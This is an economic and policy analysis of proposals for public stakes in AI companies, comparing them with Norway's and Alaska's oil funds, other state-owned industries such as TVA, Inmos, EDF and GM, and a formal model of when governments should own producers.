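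The Intel deal breaks the first of these rules. The Commerce Department holds the shares, distributes the chip grants and runs the export controls on chips. AI could have had a similar arrangement. Semafor reports that Lutnick led the export controls on Anthropic's models while also favoring a fund to hold AI shares. A separate fund would be an improvement, but a president who could dismiss both its managers and the regulators could still make them work together.

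Strict firewalls would also keep the public from using its shares to make AI safer. Kalash accepts this, and would use contracts instead. In return for public computing power or other support, a company could agree to keep essential government services running and to deposit its safety documents with a third party in case the company fails. Those conditions would protect the public more than the government's passive shares in Intel do, but only against problems the contract's drafters foresaw.

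### Why a company might offer a stake

According to Avcioglu, Altman justifies a public stake as the best way to share the gains from AI. Kalash suggests a more self-interested reason, that a stake of a few percent could be "political insurance" because it might cost a company less than harsh regulation, an antitrust case or a forced breakup.

Giving up the shares could be a good deal for OpenAI's owners. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance of a law that would halve the company's value. On average, that risk costs them 5% of the company, the same as the proposed gift. If the gift removed the risk, they would break even, and if the risk were any larger, they would come out ahead. The public would then receive $42.6 billion but go without a law it might have needed.

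The offer became public when OpenAI had reason to seek the government's goodwill. The government had just asked the company to delay GPT-5.6, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reported in April that critics saw OpenAI's policy paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism." However, Altman had first suggested a stake more than a year before the delay, so the delay can't have prompted the idea. OpenAI could want both to gain goodwill and to benefit the public, and the terms of a deal would matter more than which motive was stronger.

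OpenAI also benefits if its competitors have to give away the same 5% stake. Google's parent and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, so giving away 5% of either would cost its shareholders more than it would cost OpenAI's. Much of what they gave up would also be stock in an advertising business. This gives Meta a financial reason for its lack of interest.

A company also wouldn't know how long its protection would last. Reuters reports that in May 2026, after Intel's shares had soared, Trump said he "should have asked for more." The passive terms of the Intel deal limit how the government votes its shares, but they don't stop a president from later seeking a larger stake.

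## What do the funds of Norway and Alaska show?

Norway and Alaska have each turned public oil into a large investment fund, and people who want a public AI fund often cite them. Altman's 5% plan, for example, took Alaska's fund as its model. Both funds are good evidence that a government can save a windfall for decades. They are weaker evidence about public control of companies, because their designers wanted to save and share oil income, not to direct companies.

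### Norway saves abroad

Norway created its Government Pension Fund Global in 1990 and first put money into it in 1996, according to IR Impact's *NBIM* (2020). NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reported that the fund held 22,014 billion kroner on September 30, 2026. That is about $2.3 trillion, or roughly $400,000 for each Norwegian. The Sanders fund, at its estimated $7 trillion, would hold about $20,600 for each American.

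*The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2022) explains that, by law, all of the state's net cash from oil and gas goes into the fund, and money comes out only when Parliament votes for it. The ministry deposits the money with Norges Bank, the central bank, and an arm of the bank invests it outside Norway. Spending so much oil money at home would push up prices and the exchange rate. Investing abroad also shields the managers from politicians who want them to help a struggling local factory.

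Since 2001, a rule has tied spending from the fund to its expected return after inflation, which the government now puts at 3% a year. If the fund's value changes sharply, the government spreads the adjustment over several years. The draft budget for 2026 drew 579 billion kroner, or 2.8% of the fund, according to Energy Market Price (2025). That is about $10,000 a person, but Norwegians get no check. The money goes into the general budget, which pays for things like schools and pensions. In its 2026 white paper, the government estimates that money from the fund will cover about 27% of central government spending.

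The managers have little freedom in choosing what to buy, because they mostly follow an index set by the ministry. The index covers thousands of companies and bonds, with 70% in shares. At the end of 2025 the fund owned parts of 7,201 companies, and on average it held 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Annual Report 2025*. The fund may not hold more than 10% of any company's voting shares, except in listed property companies. Sanders wants a public stake of 50% in every large AI company, which is five times that limit.

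The managers also cast the fund's votes without asking the ministry. They voted at 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025 and supported 73 sustainability proposals, down from 160 the year before, IPE (2026) reports. With such small holdings, they can protest but seldom decide the outcome. The fund's governance chief has complained about share classes that give founders extra votes, according to Hiru News' *Mighty Norway wealth fund warns of erosion in shareholder rights*. Zuckerberg holds such shares at Meta, so the fund cannot outvote him.

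The fund's ethical guidelines also let it refuse to own a company because of its products, such as nuclear weapons, or its conduct, such as serious human rights violations. Until late 2025 an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which to drop, and the central bank's board usually agreed. That year the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar over the use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration protested, and weeks later Norway's Parliament voted to pause such sales. The fund made none in the following year, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. The Norwegian government denied that it was afraid of upsetting the United States, where the fund holds more than half of its assets.

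On October 15, 2026, a commission proposed new rules for Norway's oil fund. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that the central bank would get more responsibility for following up on companies. The fund's ethics council would lose its right to recommend excluding companies, and the fund could invest in nuclear weapons makers from allied countries. The council's head, Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the government adopted the plan, because the council would become an advisory group with no power (ABC Color, *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza*, 2026).

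Excluding a company gives the fund little control over it, because another investor buys the shares and the company carries on. Even so, selling a small stake in a bulldozer maker was enough to cause trouble with a foreign government and put the rules in doubt. An American fund wouldn't depend on a foreign government in this way, but it would still have reason to avoid offending the companies that pay for its checks.

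### Alaska pays a dividend

Alaska received $900 million from a single sale of oil leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease income into a permanent fund. The constitution allows the legislature to spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

Some Alaskans wanted a development bank that would lend to local businesses. In 1980 the legislature chose a savings trust instead and created a state corporation to invest it prudently around the world. The governor appoints the corporation's six trustees, two of whom are members of the cabinet. The corporation votes its shares as an ordinary financial investor, directly or through the managers it hires. By 2025 the fund was worth more than $80 billion.

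Alaska's first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000 for every resident. For the next three decades the state followed a formula that paid out about half of the fund's average earnings. Alaskans grew attached to the dividend. In 1999 politicians asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% voted no.

Oil prices fell in 2014, and Alaska, which has no state income tax, ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, cutting it to $1,022. Critics sued, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like any other spending, even though a legal formula sets its amount. A 2018 law then let the legislature withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year for both dividends and government services, but did not specify how to divide the money between them. The next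 governor, Mike Dunleavy, won office that year after promising to restore the full dividend, and he and the legislature fought over it almost every year afterwards.

The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled since then. The old formula would have paid around $3,800. Most of the 5% draw now goes to public services. That may well be the better use of the money, since schools and roads have to be paid for, but it isn't what the dividend's early supporters had in mind.

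The Sanders bill also has a 5% limit and leaves the use of the money to Congress, so it would invite the same fight every year. Alaska's experience suggests that voters will defend a fund that pays them directly, but that their support won't protect the size of the payment when the government needs cash. The fund's managers can't entirely avoid the dispute either. In 2021 the trustees dismissed the chief executive, who had opposed larger withdrawals, and legislators ordered an inquiry into whether the governor was behind the dismissal.

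### Who directs Norwegian oil?

Norway does control its oil industry, but not through the fund. The state owns the oil under its seabed. Companies need a license to look for oil, and they need the government to approve their plans before they develop a large field. The state taxes profits from production at 78%. It also owns direct shares in many fields and pays its part of the costs.

Norway also has a national oil company, Equinor, which began as Statoil in 1972. The state owns 67% of it, according to the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank that defends the Sanders plan. The group notes that Norway classifies Equinor as a state-owned enterprise, one of the companies in which it holds large stakes for strategic reasons, and keeps these stakes separate from its diversified fund. By that classification, Sanders's fund would be a collection of partly state-owned enterprises, despite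 the name of his bill.

Norway's ownership of Equinor has often mattered less than its other powers over the oil industry. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, the government ordered a production cut of 250,000 barrels a day for June. It did this by changing production permits, so the cut applied to fields run by private companies as well as Equinor's. The AI equivalent would be an order to slow training at every developer, regardless of who owned it.

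The state has been much more reserved as a shareholder. In 2009 environmental groups asked Statoil's annual meeting to pull the company out of Canada's oil sands, which take a lot of energy to exploit. The state had enough votes to pass the motion alone, but voted against it because it held that the board should make business decisions. A government that owns two-thirds of a company can direct it, but may have good reasons not to, such as keeping private investors willing to own the rest.

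For control of AI, then, Equinor and the licenses are a closer parallel than the fund. An American version would have one developer majority-owned by the government competing with private ones, all under the same permits. The parallel is imperfect because a company that dislikes Norway's terms has to leave the oil behind, whereas AI researchers can take most of what they know to another country. The United States has some control over the industry through chips, electricity and data center permits, but less than Norway has over oil companies by owning the seabed.

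### Is AI profit like oil rent?

Economists use "rent" for income beyond what it takes to bring something into use. A barrel of Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $98 on November 5, 2026, according to the Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*. If a field can produce a barrel for $30, including a normal return for its investors, the other $68 is rent. Because nobody created the oil, the public that owns the seabed has a much stronger claim to that $68 than the company does.

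A government can also take most of the rent without stopping production if it shares the costs. Suppose it takes 78% of a field's revenue and pays 78% of its costs. A company that would have spent $100 million to earn $150 million now spends $22 million to earn $33 million. It still makes 50% on its money, so it has reason to drill. Norway's tax works roughly like this, because companies can deduct their investments quickly and get money back for losses. Under the Sanders bill, by contrast, the fund would pay nothing toward a new data center.

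AI profits also have a different origin from oil profits. They have to repay the investors who bought the chips and the engineers who made the models work, and many of those investors will lose their money. A tax that treated all of this income as rent would discourage people from investing in the next model.

The reply is that developers did find something valuable that they hadn't made. The People's Policy Project restates Sanders's claim about the public's writing as an argument that companies should pay for that writing so that they don't keep a windfall. Public money also paid for much of the research. American and Canadian agencies supported work on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, for decades when few companies were interested.

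But Norway's fund exists partly to replace oil, which is gone once sold, with shares that later generations can still own. Training on a book doesn't use the book up, so there is nothing to replace. This doesn't fully answer the argument, since copyright already makes people pay for copying things that copying doesn't use up, and an author can lose income if a model writes cheap substitutes for her books. In 2025, though, a federal judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, about $3,000 a book. That money was for the rights holders, and it isn't obvious why a claim like theirs should become a dividend for everyone.

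Competition poses a further difficulty that supporters rarely discuss. If every developer can use the same public knowledge, competition should pass much of its value on to customers through better or cheaper models. High profits would then come from whatever is scarce, such as chips, talent or an early lead, rather than from the public knowledge that makes the models useful. That knowledge could still contribute to profits if website owners blocked newcomers after the first developers had copied their sites, or if only a few companies could afford to use it, which is close to the present situation.

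The knowledge also does not belong to Americans alone. If half of the profits were payment for humanity's writing, and each person had an equal claim, Americans would be owed about 4% of that half, or 2% of the profits. An American fund that kept the whole half would also receive a windfall, because the rest would be owed to people in other countries.

The argument suggests an upper limit on the public share, which is the rent, but it can't produce a percentage by itself, and certainly not 50%. Suppose investors have put $500 billion into a developer and need 12% a year, or $60 billion, to make the risk worthwhile. If the company earns $100 billion a year, the rent is $40 billion. A fund with half of the stock has a claim to $50 billion, which is more than all of the rent. The investors are left with a 10% return, less than they needed to justify investing.

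If the company earns $200 billion, the rent is $140 billion, which covers the fund's $100 billion. The rent covers half of the profits only when the company earns at least $120 billion, twice the $60 billion its investors needed. This assumes that the founders and engineers deserve none of the rent. If common knowledge accounted for half of the rent, the public could claim $20 billion of a $100 billion profit, or $70 billion of a $200 billion profit. A developer that makes no profit yet would owe nothing.

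So the argument supports a tax on unusually high profits much better than it supports public ownership of a fixed half of every company's stock. The argument will become more persuasive if AI profits become as large as investors hope. People can also want to share those profits because they would be distributed very unequally, in which case the origin of the training data hardly matters.

### One industry or the whole market?

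Norway spreads its savings because its government already depends on oil. For the same reason, it decided in 2019 to sell the fund's shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil. A fund that holds only AI shares concentrates its savings instead, and market movements in the autumn of 2026 gave a fair idea of the risk.

By November 20, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen more than 10% from its October 6 record, according to *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*, an AP report carried by The New Indian Express. Investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off. Candidates who wanted to slow data center construction had also just won elections.

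The Nasdaq composite, which has more technology stocks, did worse. AP reported that it stood at 24,315 on November 5, 11.9% below its October record, so the record was about 27,600. It closed at 22,618 on November 20, according to CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026). That was about 18% below the record.

Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, according to UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*, which relays reporting by Fortune. Part of the fall was due to a scandal that had brought down the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The board reinstated him on November 23 and the shares jumped 31%, though they ended the month about 36% below their record.

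The table applies these falls to a $7 trillion fund that pays out 5% of its current value, divided among 340 million people. The diversified fund has Norway's mix at the end of September, when 72.1% was in shares, according to Kommersant's *Суверенный инвестфонд Норвегии понес квартальный убыток €26,5 млрд*. Its shares fall 10% and its other assets keep their value. The AI fund has 36% in Nvidia, the company's part of the $14 trillion behind Sanders's estimate, and the rest falls as much as the Nasdaq. These assumptions are rough, but the differences are large enough that some error would not eliminate them.

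| Fund | Loss by November 20 | Value left | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | None | $7.0 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Norway's mix | 7% | $6.5 trillion | $325 billion | $955 |
| Nasdaq composite | 18% | $5.7 trillion | $287 billion | $845 |
| AI fund | 29% | $5.0 trillion | $250 billion | $735 |
| Nvidia alone | 47.5% | $3.7 trillion | $184 billion | $540 |

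The AI fund loses about four times as much as the diversified one. Six weeks is a short period, though, and a concentrated fund would have done far better in the years before. Nvidia gained roughly 239%, 171% and 39% in the three years to 2025, according to AP. Diversification wouldn't protect a fund from a severe AI crash. Technology made up 23% of the Norwegian fund at the end of June, according to NTV's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar zarar açıkladı* (2026), and the fund's managers estimate that a severe AI correction could cost it 35% of its value.

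Averaging would delay the cut in the payout and spread it over several years. Alaska bases its withdrawal on the fund's average value over the first five of the last six years. If the AI fund had been worth $7 trillion for five years before the fall, this rule would still allow $350 billion the next year, but that would be 7% of the $5 trillion left. The fund would have to sell shares at low prices to pay it. If its value then stayed at $5 trillion, the payout would shrink by $20 billion a year until it reached $250 billion.

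Even without a crash, 5% is a lot to withdraw each year. Norway's fund has earned 4.3% a year after inflation and costs since 1998, so paying out 5% a year would have slowly reduced its real value. An AI fund could afford 5% only if AI companies did better than that for decades.

The one good argument for holding mostly AI shares is that they could work as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, AI companies will probably be very profitable, so the fund will pay most when people most need the money. The insurance fails if AI falls short of expectations, because a crash could put people out of work and cut their checks at the same time. State and local pension funds would lose money too, because they already have 9–11% of their assets in AI-related stocks, according to the analysis that UA.News reports.

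An AI fund could reduce the risk by selling most of its shares and buying shares in other companies. To reach Norway's 10% ceiling, the Sanders fund would have to sell four-fifths of every holding, or $5.6 trillion of stock, and sales on that scale would push prices down. The fund would also give up most of its votes. Norway avoids this choice by keeping its controlling stake in Equinor separate from its diversified savings, but a single fund can't hold half of every AI company and also be diversified.

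## What happened when governments owned other strategic industries?

Governments have owned companies in many strategic industries besides oil, for reasons ranging from military secrecy to saving jobs. Some worked quickly and well for decades, and others became expensive failures.

### US atomic energy

Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly a year after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It wanted to keep the bomb secret and put civilians in charge of it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government control over the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. *Nuclear Power*, a law review article on liability, states that the government would own all such material, including any made later. A member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, said Congress had never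 given a peacetime agency "such sweeping authority."

The US Atomic Energy Commission took over the army's bomb program in January 1947, along with its roughly 4,000 government workers and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and General Electric ran Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. The government owned the sites and everything they produced, and paid the costs. The contractors hired the staff and managed the work, so the scientists didn't have to become civil servants.

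Under a government monopoly, the United States went from about a dozen nuclear weapons in 1947 to more than 31,000 twenty years later. But the monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from testing its own bomb in August 1949, with help from spies who had worked at Los Alamos.

Public ownership of nuclear weapons plants did not protect the people living near them. In December 1949, operators at Hanford, the US government's plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in a secret military experiment. People living downwind found out only in 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission also promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, until Congress gave safety regulation to a separate agency in 1974.

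Civilian nuclear power developed more slowly than weapons. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under license, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission owned its reactor and a private utility operated it. Companies were reluctant to build their own plants without protection from lawsuits, so that year Congress capped their liability for accidents, which left the public carrying much of the risk.

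### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and bring electricity to a poor region where private companies had connected few farms. The president nominates the directors of this federal corporation, and the Senate confirms them. The TVA sells power mainly to city-owned and cooperative utilities, which supply about 10 million people in seven states.

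President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA's) prices to serve as a yardstick for those of private companies. Its early rates were well below the national average, and nearby private utilities cut theirs too. The utilities objected that TVA could borrow cheaply with federal backing and paid no federal income tax. They had a point, because these hidden subsidies meant that TVA's prices didn't reflect the full cost of its power.

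TVA didn't compete directly with private utilities for long. In 1939 TVA and local governments bought out the main private utility in Tennessee for about $79 million. In 1959 Congress confined TVA to roughly the territory it already served and required it to finance its power business by selling bonds. Since then TVA has mostly been a regional monopoly bordered by private utilities. An AI public option would have a harder time because its customers could switch to a private model in seconds.

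TVA's later record is uneven. It planned 17 nuclear reactors and finished seven, the last one 43 years after its construction began. Private utilities also abandoned many reactors in those decades. In 1985 TVA shut down all its operating reactors because of safety problems. In 2008 a dam at one of its coal plants collapsed and spilled about a billion gallons of ash sludge, which cost more than $1 billion to clean up.

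The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) can set its own salaries, and its chief executive made about $10 million in 2023, far more than any other federal employee. In 2020, President Trump called the pay "ridiculous" and dismissed TVA's chairman over a plan to outsource technology jobs, which TVA then dropped. In 2025 he dismissed enough directors to leave the board without a quorum for most of the year. A public AI developer whose board couldn't meet for that long would miss several generations of models.

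### Inmos, the British chip maker

The British government founded Inmos in 1978 because no British company made standard memory chips in large numbers. A state holding company, the National Enterprise Board, promised £50 million in two equal parts. The three founders (a British computer designer and two American chip specialists) and the employees received shares. Inmos hired engineers from Mostek, a Texas memory maker, and Mostek sued. Inmos built its first factory in Colorado, where experienced staff were easier to find.

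The Conservatives then won the 1979 election and didn't approve the second £25 million until 1980. They also wanted the British factory in south Wales, where unemployment was high, rather than in Bristol, where the designers worked. A year is a long delay in memory chips, where prices fall quickly and the first company to sell a new generation makes most of the profit.

Inmos made good products. It sold fast memory chips and designed the transputer, a processor meant to work in large groups, years before parallel computing became common. But it lost money for most of its life as a state company. In 1984 the government sold its 76% stake to Thorn EMI, a British electronics and music company, for £95 million. The government had paid about £65 million for the shares, though estimates that include grants and loan guarantees are considerably higher.

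The government was lucky to sell Inmos to Thorn EMI when it did, because memory prices collapsed in 1985 and Thorn EMI took heavy losses. In 1989 Thorn EMI sold Inmos to SGS-Thomson, a chip maker owned largely by French and Italian state companies. SGS-Thomson is now called STMicroelectronics, and the French and Italian governments still own part of it.

Inmos is weak evidence that governments can't own chip makers. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, and TSMC now makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC had a patient government and an experienced private partner, the Dutch company Philips, while Inmos depended on a new government that hadn't wanted it founded.

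### Nuclear power in France

France built its reactors through Électricité de France (EDF), which the state had created in 1946 by nationalizing most of the electricity industry. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and France had little oil of its own. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to build 13 large reactors quickly, and Parliament didn't vote on it.

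EDF designed the plants and managed the construction itself, and a single company, Framatome, supplied the reactors under an American license. They built reactors in long series instead of redesigning each plant, and 34 were nearly identical. France connected 58 reactors of this general type to the grid between 1977 and 1999. Nuclear power supplied less than a tenth of French electricity in 1973 and about three-quarters by 1990.

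The French audit court later put the cost of building all 58 nuclear reactors at about €96 billion in 2010 prices, including interest during construction, or roughly €1.7 billion each. Costs rose during the program, but much less than in the United States, where dozens of utilities ordered different designs. EDF borrowed most of the money from lenders who were happy to finance a state monopoly with captive customers.

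EDF then went 16 years without starting to build a reactor in France, and many of the people who knew how to build one retired. It began the next one, at Flamanville in Normandy, in 2007, with a budget of €3.3 billion and a target date of 2012. The reactor first supplied power in December 2024. The audit court put its cost at about €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, including financing.

In 2022 EDF found cracks in cooling pipes and had to shut many reactors, so its nuclear output fell to the lowest level in more than 30 years. The same year, the government made EDF sell more electricity to its competitors at a low fixed price to hold down energy bills. EDF lost €17.9 billion. The state then spent about €9.7 billion to buy the 16% of the company it didn't already own.

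The cheap electricity benefited the public. Because the government controlled EDF, it could put households ahead of the company's accounts, which may be a reasonable choice. But EDF also needed the money for repairs and new plants. A public AI developer would face the same pressure from politicians who wanted free access for voters before an election.

### General Motors, 2009 to 2013

The US government reluctantly became the majority owner of General Motors (GM). Car sales collapsed in 2008 and GM could no longer borrow, so it asked for help. The George W. Bush administration lent it money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a fund that Congress had created for the financial crisis, and argued that GM's failure would make the recession much worse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* describes what happened to the money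 after that.

The Obama administration used the loans to impose large changes before it owned any stock. In March 2009 it rejected GM's recovery plan, forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and gave the company two months to write a tougher plan. GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, and 40 days later a new company bought most of its assets. The government held 60.8% of the new company, and the Treasury chose its first board. The new GM had 75,000 US employees, down from 91,000 in 2008, and planned to close 13 of its 47 US plants.

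From then on, the government mostly left the company alone. It had announced that it would vote only on core questions, such as electing directors and approving major transactions, and would otherwise manage its majority stake in a "hands-off, commercial manner." Some loan conditions remained, including limits on executive pay and a ban on corporate jets. The government sold its shares as soon as it reasonably could.

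The government lost money on its GM shares, partly because it sold them early. The shares had cost it an average of $43.52 each, and it sold them for between $27.50 and $38.32. Its first large sale, in November 2010, cut its stake to 32%, and it sold its last shares in December 2013. GM's stock reached nearly $42 later that month, so waiting slightly longer would have reduced the loss but not eliminated it.

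The government lent GM $50.2 billion and got back $39.7 billion, a shortfall of $10.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Los Angeles Times' *Taxpayers’ bill for GM bailout* (2014) reports that the rescue fund's inspector general put the loss at $11.2 billion, including $826 million that the Treasury had written off in its claim on the old company. The inspector general and the Treasury both put the original investment at $49.5 billion, which appears to omit $0.7 billion in support for GM's suppliers and warranties.

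Neither total includes a tax break that let the new GM deduct $45 billion of the old company's losses and other costs from its future profits, which a company normally can't do after a bankruptcy. At the 35% tax rate of the time, that could save GM almost $16 billion. The Treasury would have recovered part of this through a higher price for its shares. The bailout also saved jobs, taxes and suppliers that would have disappeared if GM had closed, though nobody can measure those precisely.

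The hands-off approach had another drawback. For about a decade, GM failed to fix a faulty ignition switch that could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. A majority stake gave the Treasury the votes to replace GM's directors, but it did not give the Treasury information about the defect. GM began its recall in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares. A compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths.

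### When should a government own the producer?

The prison example from Hart's work rests on a formal model that covers much more than prisons. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, imagine a manager who can put effort into two kinds of innovation that no contract can describe beforehand. An effort of *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. An effort of *i* on improving quality adds *β(i)*, after the expense of the improvement. If each unit of effort costs the manager one unit, society's net gain is:

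*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*

Suppose first that the manager owns the business. She can cut costs without asking anyone, keeps all the savings and ignores the damage to quality, so she keeps cutting until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of cost, or *c′(e) = 1*. But she has to sell any quality improvement to the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. She therefore stops improving quality when *½β′(i) = 1*, which is earlier than would be best for society.

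If the government owns the business and employs her, she needs its permission for any change, so she has no reason to develop a cost cut that does more harm than good. But she also earns less from a good idea, because the government can carry out part of it without her. She can bargain only over the remaining fraction, *λ* (lambda), and gets half of that, so she stops adding effort when *(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1* and *(λ/2)β′(i) = 1*. She puts too little effort into both kinds of innovation, and very little if she is easy to replace.

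The table shows society's net gain in an invented example. Cost-cutting saves 20√*e*, and quality innovation adds 8√*i* where it matters little and 40√*i* where it matters a lot.

| Damage to quality per $1 saved | Importance of quality innovation | Private owner | Public owner, replaceable manager (λ = ½) | Public owner, indispensable manager (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | Low | 92 | 42 | 73 |
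| 80 cents | Low | −48 | 9 | 15 |
| 80 cents | High | 240 | 177 | 303 |

Garbage collection resembles the first row, where private ownership is clearly better. Prisons resemble the second, where the damage from private cost-cutting outweighs everything else. Frontier AI is probably closest to the third, because skipping safety work can do great harm and new ideas are very valuable. In that case, whether public or private ownership is better depends on how hard the manager is to replace. An irreplaceable public employee bargains for half the value of her ideas, exactly as a private owner does, so the government gets the same innovation and avoids the harmful cost-cutting.

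The model assumes that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, but skipping one test of a dangerous AI system could do harm that far exceeds them. This strengthens the case for public control. The model also assumes that the government is the customer, whereas AI developers sell mostly to businesses and the public. Competition for those customers makes private owners care about quality, but only the quality that customers notice and pay for.

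Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who don't serve the public. They think corruption weakens the case for private contractors, because a politician can sell a valuable contract for a bribe. But a politician can also fill a state company with supporters or favored workers, and they think this patronage weakens the case for public ownership. AI would carry both risks, because the contracts are enormous and every state would like a data center.

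In their two military examples, they favor private companies for designing weapons but public control of nuclear weapons and the armed forces. Innovation is very important in weapons design, and a contract can specify how far a missile must fly. But a private owner of nuclear weapons or an army could threaten to withhold them in an emergency, or even to use them. State ownership doesn't remove this danger, since generals sometimes attempt coups, but it lets a government dismiss a general as soon as it suspects him. With a private company, the government might have to wait for a breach of contract, and by then it could be too late.

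### Companies before and after privatization

Most of the statistical evidence comes from governments that sold companies to private owners. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) surveyed this research after more than 100 countries had adopted such sales over two decades. Three of the studies used the same measures to compare the three years before each sale with the three years after, for a little over 200 companies in 41 countries.

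The companies improved on most of those measures. Average profit rose from 8.6% of sales to 12.6%. Sales per employee, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 19%, and four-fifths of the companies with data improved. Investment rose from 14% of sales to 19%. Average employment hardly changed, but the changes varied widely between companies. Argentina's national railway, which another study covered, cut its workforce from 92,000 to under 19,000.

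These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of ownership, because governments tend to sell the healthiest companies first, and the ones they sell on the stock market are usually the largest and best known. Governments also often open an industry to competition at the same time as they privatize it. In telecommunications, Megginson and Netter found clearer benefits from competition than from privatization alone.

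State companies can also improve before the state sells them. Canadian National, a state-owned railway, was much less productive than its private rival Canadian Pacific in the 1980s. It caught up between 1992 and 1995, while the state still owned it, and pulled ahead after the sale. The coming sale may have given its managers a reason to reform, but the case shows that a state-owned company can match a private one if its owner demands it.

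Newer research tries harder to compare similar companies. *The Effects of Privatization on Firm Productivity in China* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matched privatized Chinese companies with similar ones and compared how each group changed over time. Privatization raised productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by 13–15%. The gain seems to have come from better management. It was larger in competitive industries and smaller for large companies supervised by the central government.

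Matching can't fully correct for selection, since officials may have known things about a company's prospects that don't appear in the data. *Can a Tiger Change Its Stripes?* (Harrison, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for how governments choose which companies to sell. It finds that privatized Chinese companies still performed worse than companies that had always been private, despite receiving more government support. Their productivity, however, grew at least as fast. In Finland, Lähdemäki (2024) compared privatized factories with similar private ones between 1988 and 2012 and found that privatization raised sales per worker by reducing the number of workers.

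These studies are strong evidence that state ownership usually lowers productivity, but much weaker evidence about the effects of nationalizing a successful AI developer. Buying OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have the opposite effect of selling a neglected steel mill. The studies also mainly measure profit, output and efficiency. If a public owner delayed a dangerous model by six months, these measures would record the delay as lost productivity but not the accident it prevented.

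### Would a state-owned AI developer keep up?

None of the five cases matches a frontier developer in every important respect. Atomic energy comes closest, but its scientists had few rival employers, so Inmos is the better guide to hiring.

| Case | Rapid technical change | Staff with rival offers | Very large capital needs | Secrecy | Serious harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic energy | Yes | Few | Yes | Extreme | Yes |
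| TVA | No | Some | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Inmos | Yes | Many | Yes, for its size | Trade secrets | No |
| French nuclear power | Limited by choice | Few | Yes | Some | Yes |
| General Motors | Moderate | Some | Yes | Trade secrets | Yes, through defects |

Pay would be an immediate problem for a state-owned AI developer. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even if few people received that much, a developer on civil service pay would lose many of its best researchers within weeks. Congress could exempt the developer from the federal pay scale, as it exempted TVA, but TVA's chief executive became a political target for earning what private utilities pay. GM's chief executive complained in 2010 that limits on executive pay made hiring harder.

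A state-owned AI developer would find it harder to match private companies' stock than their salaries. Inmos could offer engineers shares because the state owned only part of it. A fully nationalized developer would have no shares to give, and large cash bonuses funded by taxpayers would be unpopular. Governments can avoid their own pay scales by using contractors, as at Los Alamos, where the University of California could hire physicists on its own terms. But many of those physicists left for universities soon after the war ended, when the work seemed less urgent. A public mission could attract some AI researchers who distrust private companies, but they might stay only as long as they believed in it.

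The model gives reasons both for and against public ownership where staff are concerned. Researchers who are hard to replace have a high *λ*, so they could bargain for good terms from a public owner and would keep innovating, but only if the owner is allowed to pay them. But Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) explains a stronger form of Hart's point about the indispensable mine manager, in which an asset that is productive only with one particular person should belong to that person. The researchers at any one AI company aren't quite that indispensable, because several other companies employ people who can train similar models.

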